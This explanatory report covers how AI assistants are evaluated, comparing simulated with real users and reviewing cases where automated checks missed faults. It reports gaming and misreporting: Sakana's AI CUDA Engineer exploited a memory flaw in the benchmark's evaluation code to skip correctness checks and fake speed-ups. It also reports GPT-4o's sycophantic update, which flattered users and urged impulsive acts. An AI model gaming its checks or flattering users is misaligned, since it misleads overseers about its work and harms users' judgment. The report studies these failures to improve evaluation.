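Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and models have improved a lot since then, but it is less clear how much this helps a patient who doesn't know what to mention. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this problem the "preformulation gap". Tests usually give a model a case that somebody has already put into words, while a real patient has to find the words. Doctors deal with this by taking a history. In a classic study cited in the paper, the diagnosis a doctor reached from the referral letter and the history matched the final one for 66 of 80 patients.

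A chatbot can also question users about their symptoms. For *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) had 13,917 Fitbit app users describe their own symptoms to one of five chatbots built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before giving their final list of possible diagnoses, and were on average 27.6% more accurate. This suggests that better interviewing can recover much of the first loss that Bean and colleagues found. The trial scored the chatbot's list against the diagnoses users said their doctors had given them, so it didn't measure whether users understood the list or acted on it.

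In Google's *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), 802 adults used Gemini 2.5 Flash to prepare for a doctor's appointment. 73.8% felt prepared after using a version that led them through the preparation in steps, compared with 57.0% after using a plain chatbot. Clinicians who read the transcripts also preferred the structured version, but their ratings of individual conversations were not significantly correlated with the patients' own. Tan and colleagues tested for correlations stronger than 0.30, so a weaker correlation may exist. Patients answered the survey after only about half of the conversations.

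Neither trial repeats Bean and colleagues' design or compares real patients with simulated ones. But they show that people can get more from a model when it leads the conversation, and that reading the transcript is still a limited way to find out what people got from it.

### Comparing 31 simulators with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested simulation more directly, using customer service. They had 451 people in the United States play the customer in τ-bench's 165 airline and retail tasks, in three separate batches that each covered every task. They then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2, and scored each simulator on a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100.

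The index averages six scores. Four cover behaviour: communication style, how much information the user gives and when, how the user handles uncertainty and asks questions, and how the user reacts to errors. Each of these averages several simple measurements, such as the share of turns that contain a polite phrase. If M is the simulator's figure and H is the human one, the score for a measurement is

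100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

The score is 100 when the two figures match. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, for a score of about 48. GPT-4o sent messages of three words or fewer in 1.0% of turns, compared with 29.0% for people, for a score of about 7.

The fifth score measures whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculated the calibration error,

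ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − h_b|

where s_b and h_b are the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people at level b, and n_b / N is that level's share of the tasks. The sixth score uses MAE, the average gap between the simulator's survey ratings and people's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The index is then

USI = [D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100(1 − ECE) + 100(1 − MAE)] / 6

where D₁ to D₄ are the four behaviour scores. When Zhou and colleagues compared the batches of people with one another, people scored 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. It came fairly close to people in its reactions to errors (87.6 against 93.5) but was far off in communication style (45.1 against 87.4).

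A score of 76 doesn't mean that a simulator is 76% realistic. The behaviour scores compare overall rates, so a simulator that is polite as often as people are, but at the wrong moments, could still score well. The score for reacting to errors counts angry words and changes of plan whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. The six scores are also weighted equally, though nobody has shown that they are equally important.

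The transcripts illustrate the difference. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The person typed only a name and postcode, got an authentication error, tried again, and didn't know which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences, thanked the agent and finished in three turns. When an agent looked up the wrong booking, a person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else to try.

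Cooperative customers make the agent look better. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people.

Zhou and colleagues examined ratings most closely for GPT-5.1. On a three-level scale, it rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did. People who had taken part in the conversations often found the agent robotic. GPT-5.1 also gave much higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but it was slightly stricter in judging whether the agent had completed the task.

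Simulated users can also be less generous than real ones. For *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people complete shopping tasks with Amazon's assistant, Rufus, then built a "digital twin" of each person from their background and had it repeat the tasks. The twins tended to rate their own satisfaction more cautiously than the shoppers did.

### Dialect and country

Simulated users may also represent some groups better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using GPT-4o as the agent. The calibration error here is the same kind of measure as in the index and is given in percentage points.

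| Participants aged 18–34 | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

With about 40 people in each group, the differences in success rate between countries could easily be due to chance, and some of the differences in calibration error may be too. The evidence on dialect is stronger. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap in success rate remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Calibration error was 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

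The researchers compared every group with the same simulated results, which averaged 50% because of how they chose the tasks. A developer relying on these results would have been about right on the average for one group and 11 points too optimistic for the other.

Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on tasks where it failed all five times with simulated users. We put less weight on this result because the researchers used those same five runs to decide which tasks were hard. A task with a true success rate of 30% fails five times in a row about 17% of the time, so some of these tasks probably looked harder than they were. This problem doesn't explain the gap between dialects.

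### Simulators that ignore their instructions

A simulator may also fail to follow its instructions. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) ran seven simulators on 375 customer-service tasks, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which simulator played the customer. A company that changed both its agent and its simulator could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in the agent.

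For each task, a model wrote several criteria based on the simulator's instructions, such as not inventing information or giving details before the agent asks for them. A conversation counts as faithful only if the simulator meets every criterion, which is a strict standard. With 5.7 criteria per task, a simulator that met each one 97% of the time would be faithful in only about 84% of conversations, if its failures were independent. The best simulator, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 86.4%, and the worst, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 59.9%.

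The simulators broke their instructions in 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded. Most often, they gave information too early. One began by stating its name and phone number before the agent had asked for either. Such behavior had little effect on the agent's success rate, but in successful conversations it saved the agent about one tool call on average. The agent still got full credit for these easier tasks, and if developers train it on such conversations, it gets less practice at finding out what a customer needs.

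In one of the stranger failures, a simulator said it was turning off its phone's airplane mode but never did so. Jain and Sandhu used an AI judge to apply the criteria, and it passed 23 of the 54 conversations in which a simulator skipped a required action on its device on every criterion. The true rate of unfaithful conversations may therefore be higher than measured.

These scores measure obedience to a brief, and a perfectly obedient simulator could still be nothing like a real customer.

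### Why a more capable model may not be a more realistic user

Stronger models did not consistently score higher on the index. OpenAI's newer models did tend to outscore its older ones, with 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 71.2 for GPT-4o and 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the tiny Qwen 2.5 7B at 69.5. Zhou and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Naous and colleagues, which found that better assistants did not make better simulators. None of the 31 simulators is among today's best models, so the pattern could have changed since.

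One likely reason is that developers train models to be clear, complete and patient assistants, while real customers forget order numbers, misread questions and lose their temper. A simulator also has the whole brief throughout the conversation. A more capable model is better at using all of it, which helps it describe an important symptom well but doesn't necessarily help it act like someone who has overlooked that symptom.

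A simulator also can't act on facts missing from its brief. A model playing the mother in the New Year example might object to a cold phrase, but it would have no reason to object to a written message unless the brief mentioned the family's custom.

More detailed instructions have had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but also expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a narrower change. They told simulated users to be less polite, which reduced the calibration gap for some of the groups that the simulated users had represented worst.

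Training simulators on human conversations seems a more natural solution. The four specialised simulators of this kind that Zhou and colleagues tested scored only 46.9 to 67.2, but this is weak evidence against the approach because several were small models that struggled to follow a complicated brief.

### What simulated users are good for

Simulation is cheap and repeatable. Jain and Sandhu ran the same tasks seven times, changing only the simulated customer, and one of the better simulators cost less than two cents per conversation. A developer can also keep the simulator fixed and compare two versions of an agent overnight, or check that a repaired fault hasn't come back. Since the choice of simulator affects the score so much, it makes sense to repeat important comparisons with a second simulator.

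Simulated users are also useful for finding faults early. An agent that cancels the wrong order for a patient, articulate customer will probably do the same to an impatient one. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the first group and about a quarter of the second. Simulation therefore seems good at exposing the agent's own errors. Somebody still has to read the failed simulations, because the simulator alone caused 40% of them. The people who reviewed the coffee-ordering agent also found its faults in generated test conversations.

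Simulated users can also suggest design improvements. Sun and colleagues found that digital twins of shoppers gave feedback similar to the real shoppers' and usually made the same decision about whether to buy. But only about 2% of the twins chose the same product as the shopper they imitated. As with ratings of jokes and speech, overall patterns were easier to predict than individual responses.

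Success with a simulator is weaker evidence than failure, because the simulator may have made the task too easy. Even a ranking of two agents can be wrong if one of them copes much better with vague or irritable customers. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and difficulty level, and reporting whether the ranking holds. Evidence from people is necessary for claims about how often real users succeed, how satisfied they are, which groups fare worse and what users do with the advice. Bean and colleagues want medical chatbots to be tested with real users before release.

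It also matters whether participants are acting. Those in the trial by Bean and colleagues acted out written situations, as did the people who played customers on τ-bench. Bean and colleagues point out that their participants did not feel the urgency and stress of real symptoms. The people who used the Fitbit and Google Health chatbots had real symptoms and appointments, so their behaviour is better evidence of how patients use such advice, but the right answer for each of them is harder to establish.

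## When have people noticed faults that automated evaluation missed?

AI companies seldom publish what their tests missed, but when a fault annoys enough customers, they sometimes write a postmortem, a report on what went wrong and why nobody caught it sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic have published such reports on four of the five cases below. The fifth case began when outsiders checked a company's published results. The companies relied mostly on benchmarks, software tests and usage statistics, and wrote little about AI judges in their reports. But missing evidence limits these checks just as it limits a judge.

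### GPT-4o becomes a flatterer

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the checks OpenAI ran before the release. Offline evaluations, which run a model on stored prompts, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. In A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and tracked their ratings, preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it.

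OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch, were the first to have doubts. Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, which later caused the trouble. OpenAI weighed these doubts against the good scores and launched the update.

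The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had accepted that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old model on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI responded to its users within two days of the full release, but it had not acted on its testers' doubts before launch. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, argues that this is a natural mistake for researchers, who are used to trusting what they can measure. He thinks OpenAI had hundreds of signals to look at before the release, and it is easy to assume that so many cover everything.

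OpenAI could have given a judge most of the missing evidence. Its published standard for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI could have instructed a judge to look for sycophancy in the model's replies to angry or impulsive users.

However, some of the evidence was inaccessible. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In April, nobody could have had a record of how months of flattery would affect a user.

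The testers were only partly unprimed. Nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, but they were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's standards and that they were testing a new version. Ordinary users were closer to unprimed, because OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it proactively. The users in the A/B tests were probably also closer to unprimed, and they liked the model, so unprimed people can evidently enjoy a fault instead of reporting it.

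### Claude's answers get worse in 2025

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics did not show the fall in quality that some Claude users began to report in early August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The company began to investigate in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

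Users were describing the effects of three separate bugs, so their reports did not fit together:

- A routing error sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs.
- A misconfiguration corrupted some output, so that Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer, or syntax errors in code.
- A fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into machine instructions, sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration.

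Anthropic introduced the routing error on 5 August and deployed its first fixes between 2 and 4 September. It confirmed two bugs on 9 September in the status notice *Model output quality* (2025) and thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped find them. Users who noticed the routing error at the start therefore waited about five weeks for public confirmation.

The figures in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* help explain why a benchmark could miss the routing error. It affected only about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. Suppose Claude normally answers 80% of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly, and that misrouting halves its success rate to 40%. The overall score would fall by

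0.008 × 40 = 0.32 percentage points

Chance alone typically moves a score on 1,000 questions by about 1.3 points (√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.013), so nobody would notice the drop. A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers then made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. On the same assumptions, the score would have fallen by 6.4 points, but only if the test ran on the same servers as customers' requests.

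An affected user could have a much worse experience than these averages suggest, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. One person's whole conversation might go badly while everyone else noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. The engineers say their evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude tended to recover from isolated mistakes.

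The bad answers were in users' conversations, but engineers lacked this evidence for a good reason. In a passage quoted by Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, Anthropic explains that its privacy controls limit when engineers can read conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. Engineers also had no clear way to connect complaints to recent infrastructure changes. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately link them to that day's traffic change.

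Better software testing might have caught some of these faults without help from users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. The compiler fault would still have been hard to test for, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault's behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic never reproduced it in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

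The first people to complain had no way of knowing about the bugs. Later ones may have read other people's complaints and started looking for mistakes. But complaints jumped on the day the routing error began to spread, so people were probably not just copying one another.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, got worse for many users in March and April 2026. The model weights had not changed. Anthropic's report on the episode traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models.

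| Change | In effect | What internal checks found | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results and much shorter waits | The tool felt less intelligent |
| Deleting old reasoning after an hour's inactivity, with a bug that repeated the deletion on every later turn | 26 March to 10 April | Nothing wrong in code reviews, software tests or internal use | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
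| A limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final answers | 16 to 20 April | No decline in several weeks of testing | Worse code |

Some users backed their complaints about Claude Code with detailed evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become more likely to start editing code before researching the problem. The symptoms she reported closely match the causes Anthropic later identified, although its postmortem does not confirm all of her claims.

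One dispute was about a setting that hid the model's reasoning from the screen. In reply to her analysis, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, said the setting affected only the display and not the reasoning itself. If he is right, users could describe the symptoms accurately and still suspect the wrong cause, because they cannot see inside the system.

Anthropic says it began looking into the reports in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. It published its full explanation on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company's early messages had implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit". Anthropic denied that it had lacked openness,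 and it had announced the lower effort setting inside the product. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems".

Automated evaluation missed the caching bug (the repeated deletion) because it wasn't supplied with the necessary evidence. The bug appeared only after someone had left a session idle for more than an hour, so a test that ran without a break would never trigger it. Anthropic's staff often used different versions of Claude Code from the public one, and an unrelated change to the display suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. A test of the public version with a long enough pause could have exposed the bug.

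The evidence about the word limit was easier to get. When Anthropic later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed a 3% drop. The security company TrustedSec had apparently measured a decline too. Nolan reports that it found a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code, counting defects, security problems and task completion. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's 3% concerns a single change on a single evaluation, but TrustedSec's result suggests that different automated tests could have caught the problem.

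The lower effort setting is harder to classify. Anthropic's tests had correctly found that it made Claude slightly worse and much faster. They did not show whether users would accept that tradeoff, which could not be known until people had used the new setting for a while. Users had earlier complained that high effort was too slow, so Anthropic lowered the default. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible, but others complained until the company changed it back.

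Some of these users had more reason than others to expect a decline. Someone whose session started losing earlier context after lunch had no reason to suspect a caching bug. But anyone who had read the notice about lower effort might have expected worse answers, and Laurenzo was looking for a decline.

### Sakana AI's impossible speed-ups

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write faster kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), and CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing them. Ordinary software evaluated each kernel by timing it and checking its output against that of a reference version. Sakana AI claimed that common operations ran 10 to 100 times faster than in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can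 Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

Sakana had also released more than 17,000 kernels, and outsiders who analysed them could not confirm the speed-ups. *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had cheated by exploiting a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which in some cases let it avoid the correctness check. By 24 February, Sakana had admitted this, apologised and started to revise its paper. The critics may have convinced the company so quickly because anyone could rerun the code, whereas Claude users were often describing an intermittent fault.

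Scaling Intelligence Lab, which made the benchmark that Sakana used, describes a similar trick in *KernelBench v0.1*. The evaluation program runs the reference version, which leaves the correct answer in memory. It then runs the new kernel and reads the result from the same place, so a kernel that does nothing will appear correct and extremely fast.

The laboratory also explains how to recognise an impossible result. Multiplying two N × N matrices takes about 2N³ arithmetic operations, which for N = 4,096 is about 137 billion. An Nvidia H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion such operations per second at the precision in question, so the multiplication must take at least

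137 × 10⁹ / (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.00014 seconds

or 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the data in and out of memory takes at least 0.03 milliseconds, but the two can overlap, so the larger figure sets the limit. If a kernel appears to finish sooner, something is wrong with the kernel or the measurement.

The people who caught this fault had reason to suspect one, since they were checking a startling claim. Sakana's own staff also had reason for suspicion, because they had already found the system reusing results from an earlier PyTorch run and discarded those results, but they still missed the memory exploit. The kernels and the evaluation code contained everything needed to find the cheat, so the missing evidence existed but had not been supplied.

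Researchers have since automated much of this checking. In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues described a new Sakana system in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* and ran it on 200 of the benchmark's tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. Some cheating kernels had appeared to run 50 to 120 times faster. The researchers also trained AI judges to read kernels for three kinds of ordinary error, with accuracies between 73% and 82%, though each judge's tuning set contained only 30 kernels.

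Other teams now routinely screen for cheating. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its results with Sakana's published kernels only after rejecting any that a detector classed as gaming the benchmark. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) used runtime checks and a language model that read the code to reject 589 kernels, or 14.5% of all submissions. The most common trick was to calculate at lower precision than the task required. Nobody knows how many cheats got past these checks. Scaling Intelligence Lab warns that new exploits keep appearing after it patches the old ones, and it still recommends that people carefully inspect any high-scoring output.

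### ChatGPT's goblins

In November 2025, ChatGPT's users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, though no evaluation score had dropped sharply and no training metric had spiked. OpenAI looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the team to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" 52%.

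The company did not find this especially alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a much bigger increase. A second investigation found that ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Goblins were therefore about 78 times as common per response with that personality as without it. The source was a reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage a playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, it tended to score answers higher if they mentioned such creatures.

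This explanation came about four months after the first count. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. When employees began testing the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, they immediately noticed how often it mentioned goblins.

A judge that grades one answer at a time has little reason to mark down an answer for mentioning a goblin, which may even be charming. The fault is visible only across many answers, which ChatGPT's logs contained but the judge was not given. Counting words is one of the simplest kinds of automated evaluation, but someone had to suggest which words to count.

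The first users to complain had not been told what to look for, and they did not identify the fault precisely. They found the model overfamiliar, and the researcher connected that impression to particular words. The employees who later tested GPT-5.5 were well prepared to spot goblins, because the company had been discussing them for months.

### When a model found what people had missed

Several people reviewed the code that introduced Claude Code's caching bug, but none of them stopped it. During its investigation, Anthropic had its automated reviewer examine the same changes again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the necessary repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

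If the two models had the same access, as the report suggests, their results differed because of skill. Access probably mattered too, since Anthropic responded by giving its reviewer access to more repositories, but it does not report how Opus 4.7 did without them. It is also unclear how useful the reviewer would have been at the time. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 three weeks after the bug, and its investigators already knew which changes to examine. They do not report how many other problems the model raised, and programmers might well ignore a reviewer that flags a dozen harmless lines for every real bug.

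A model also helped to explain the goblins. People noticed the habit, but Codex compared training outputs that contained the words with outputs for the same tasks that did not, and the comparison pointed to the reward signal. In mathematics, automated provers have exposed errors in the *Formal Conjectures* collection that its contributors had overlooked. In each of these cases, no information was needed about how a user felt, because the decisive evidence was in code, logs or formal statements, which a model can search more thoroughly than most people have time to.

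### The cases that nobody writes up

People also raise alarms that turn out to be partly or wholly mistaken. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came back online on 1 July 2026 with a new safety classifier, a filter that sent requests flagged as risky to a different model. On one set of debugging tasks, the score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, and many people online concluded that Fable 5 had become less capable. Saxton (2026) explains in *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* that only three of the twelve tasks in that run had reached the model. The filter had diverted the others, and the benchmark scored each as zero.

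The product really had become worse for developers doing security-related work, who kept running into the filter because it reacted to words as ordinary as "fix". But their complaints blamed the model for a fault in the filter around it, and in this case an automated score contributed to the mistake.

Published accounts of unfounded complaints are much harder to find, since a company has little reason to write a postmortem about a fault that did not exist. Such complaints are presumably common, given that Anthropic twice had trouble distinguishing real reports from the usual variation in feedback.

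This is why we can't use these cases to calculate how reliable people are. Let *a* be the number of real faults that people noticed after automated checks had missed them, *b* the number of false alarms, and *c* the number of faults that neither people nor the checks noticed. The share of human alarms that were correct is

a / (a + b)

and the share of the remaining faults that people caught is

a / (a + c)

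Published cases cover some of *a* but reveal almost nothing about *b* or *c*. Five successes could accompany five false alarms or 500, so people could be right 50% of the time or about 1%. OpenAI's report on GPT-4o, for example, does not include how often testers felt that a model was slightly off and it later proved fine. That figure would be much better evidence about their judgment than one memorable success.

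The faults that automated checks stop before release are a fourth missing group. There must be many of them, including some that people would have overlooked, and they rarely lead to a public report either. Using postmortems to compare people with automated checks would therefore underrate the checks.

The companies also wrote most of these accounts themselves, and some readers doubt their explanations. InfoQ quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic had deleted old reasoning to save money and that reducing delays was an excuse. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's internal evaluations or the reasons for its decisions, though its account may well be accurate.

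Finally, each of these faults either reached a great many people or attracted experts who knew where to publish their findings. OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. A fault that affects only speakers of one dialect, or people who would never think to post a complaint, might go unnoticed by the company for much longer.

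## How much should human reactions count when other measures disagree?

Before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, its expert testers felt that something was slightly off, while the users in its A/B tests seemed to like it. Both were human reactions, so a general rule of listening to people would not have told OpenAI which to follow. It helps to ask what each kind of reaction is evidence of. The man who asked a chatbot for a message to his mother about the New Year holiday could react in several ways:

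| Reaction | Example | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking at the moment | He gives the draft a thumbs-up | The draft pleased him | Flattery pleases people too |
| A felt oddity | The draft sounds wrong, but he can't say why | It differs from what he expected | The difference may be harmless |
| A reported fault | He says the draft gives the wrong date | A particular problem that someone can check | He may misidentify the cause |
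| A changed belief or action | He writes to his mother when he would have telephoned | The chatbot influenced him | The change may be good or bad |
| A later outcome | By spring, he and his mother are barely speaking | How things turned out | The message may not be the reason |

Later outcomes usually matter most to the user, but they come too late to inform a release. A thumbs-up takes one click and is available immediately, but there is now good evidence that it can be misleading.

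### Flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Half of the chatbots endorsed what the person had done, and the other half disapproved.

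After talking to the flattering chatbot, people felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again.

In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute from an online forum, in the role of the person forum members had voted to be at fault. Participants who read a flattering reply felt 43% and 62% more in the right than those who read a critical one, and were 21% and 28% less willing to make amends. Participants also wrote letters to the other person. After critical replies, 75% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after flattering ones.

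Stated trust was also a poor guide to how much a reply influenced people. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the reply more when they thought a person had written it, but it affected their view of the dispute about equally in both cases. Users who say they are sceptical of a chatbot may still be influenced by its replies.

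The experiments compared approving replies with disapproving ones, with no neutral reply, so we can't tell how much flattery raised the ratings and how much criticism lowered them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say in an earlier version of the paper that they deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts in the live chats, so some of those participants may have been right not to apologise. The forum disputes are better evidence that people preferred the worse advice, although the voters may have applied the standards of one online community.

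### Conversations that users may regret

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues from Anthropic and other institutions looked for similar problems in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They searched for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgments or take over personal decisions. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's theory that relatives and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them.

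About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for distorted beliefs, and the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

The researchers classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Anthropic's summary of the research reports that the pattern reversed when users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgments. For example, some users had sent a romantic interest or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then told Claude "it wasn't me".

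The lower ratings came from different conversations, and the study did not follow anyone over time, so it does not show that users changed their minds. The researchers often recognised harmful actions by the user's expressions of regret, so low ratings in that group partly reflect how they selected it.

The more informative finding is the exception, in which users' ratings stayed above average when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs, sometimes acting on them. People who believe something false because of a chatbot have no reason to complain about it, so a company that waits for their negative feedback may never get it.

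The AI judge that did the classifying, Claude Opus 4.5, gave ratings within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. Still, by looking for specific signs, the judge flagged a possible fault that users' ratings would have hidden, so the user's rating is not always the more reliable one when the two disagree.

Approval matters even more when developers train on it. OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the GPT-4o update, and it believes this probably made the model more agreeable. It still finds such ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence that a response had no problems.

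Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer and can supply the reward in training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each and used the preference model to select among them. Its selections did not much change the share of disempowering answers. This preference model favored such answers less than users' raw ratings would suggest, but training on its scores would probably not have removed them.

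### Programmers who thought they were faster

People can also misjudge whether a tool has helped them when flattery is not involved. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. Most of those who used it chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

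The trial measured

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saved time. The programmers expected S to be −24%. After the trial, they believed it had been −20%. The measured value was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. In other words, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, while the programmers thought it had taken about 80. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38%.

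The measured times also came from the programmers, who reported how long each task had taken. They could apparently report this well enough, but were wrong about how long the task would have taken otherwise. Nobody did the same task both ways, so a reaction such as "this saved me time" was a comparison with something the programmer had not experienced.

The result applies to old tools and to experts working on code they knew well. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a second METR trial, which began in August 2025 and included 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

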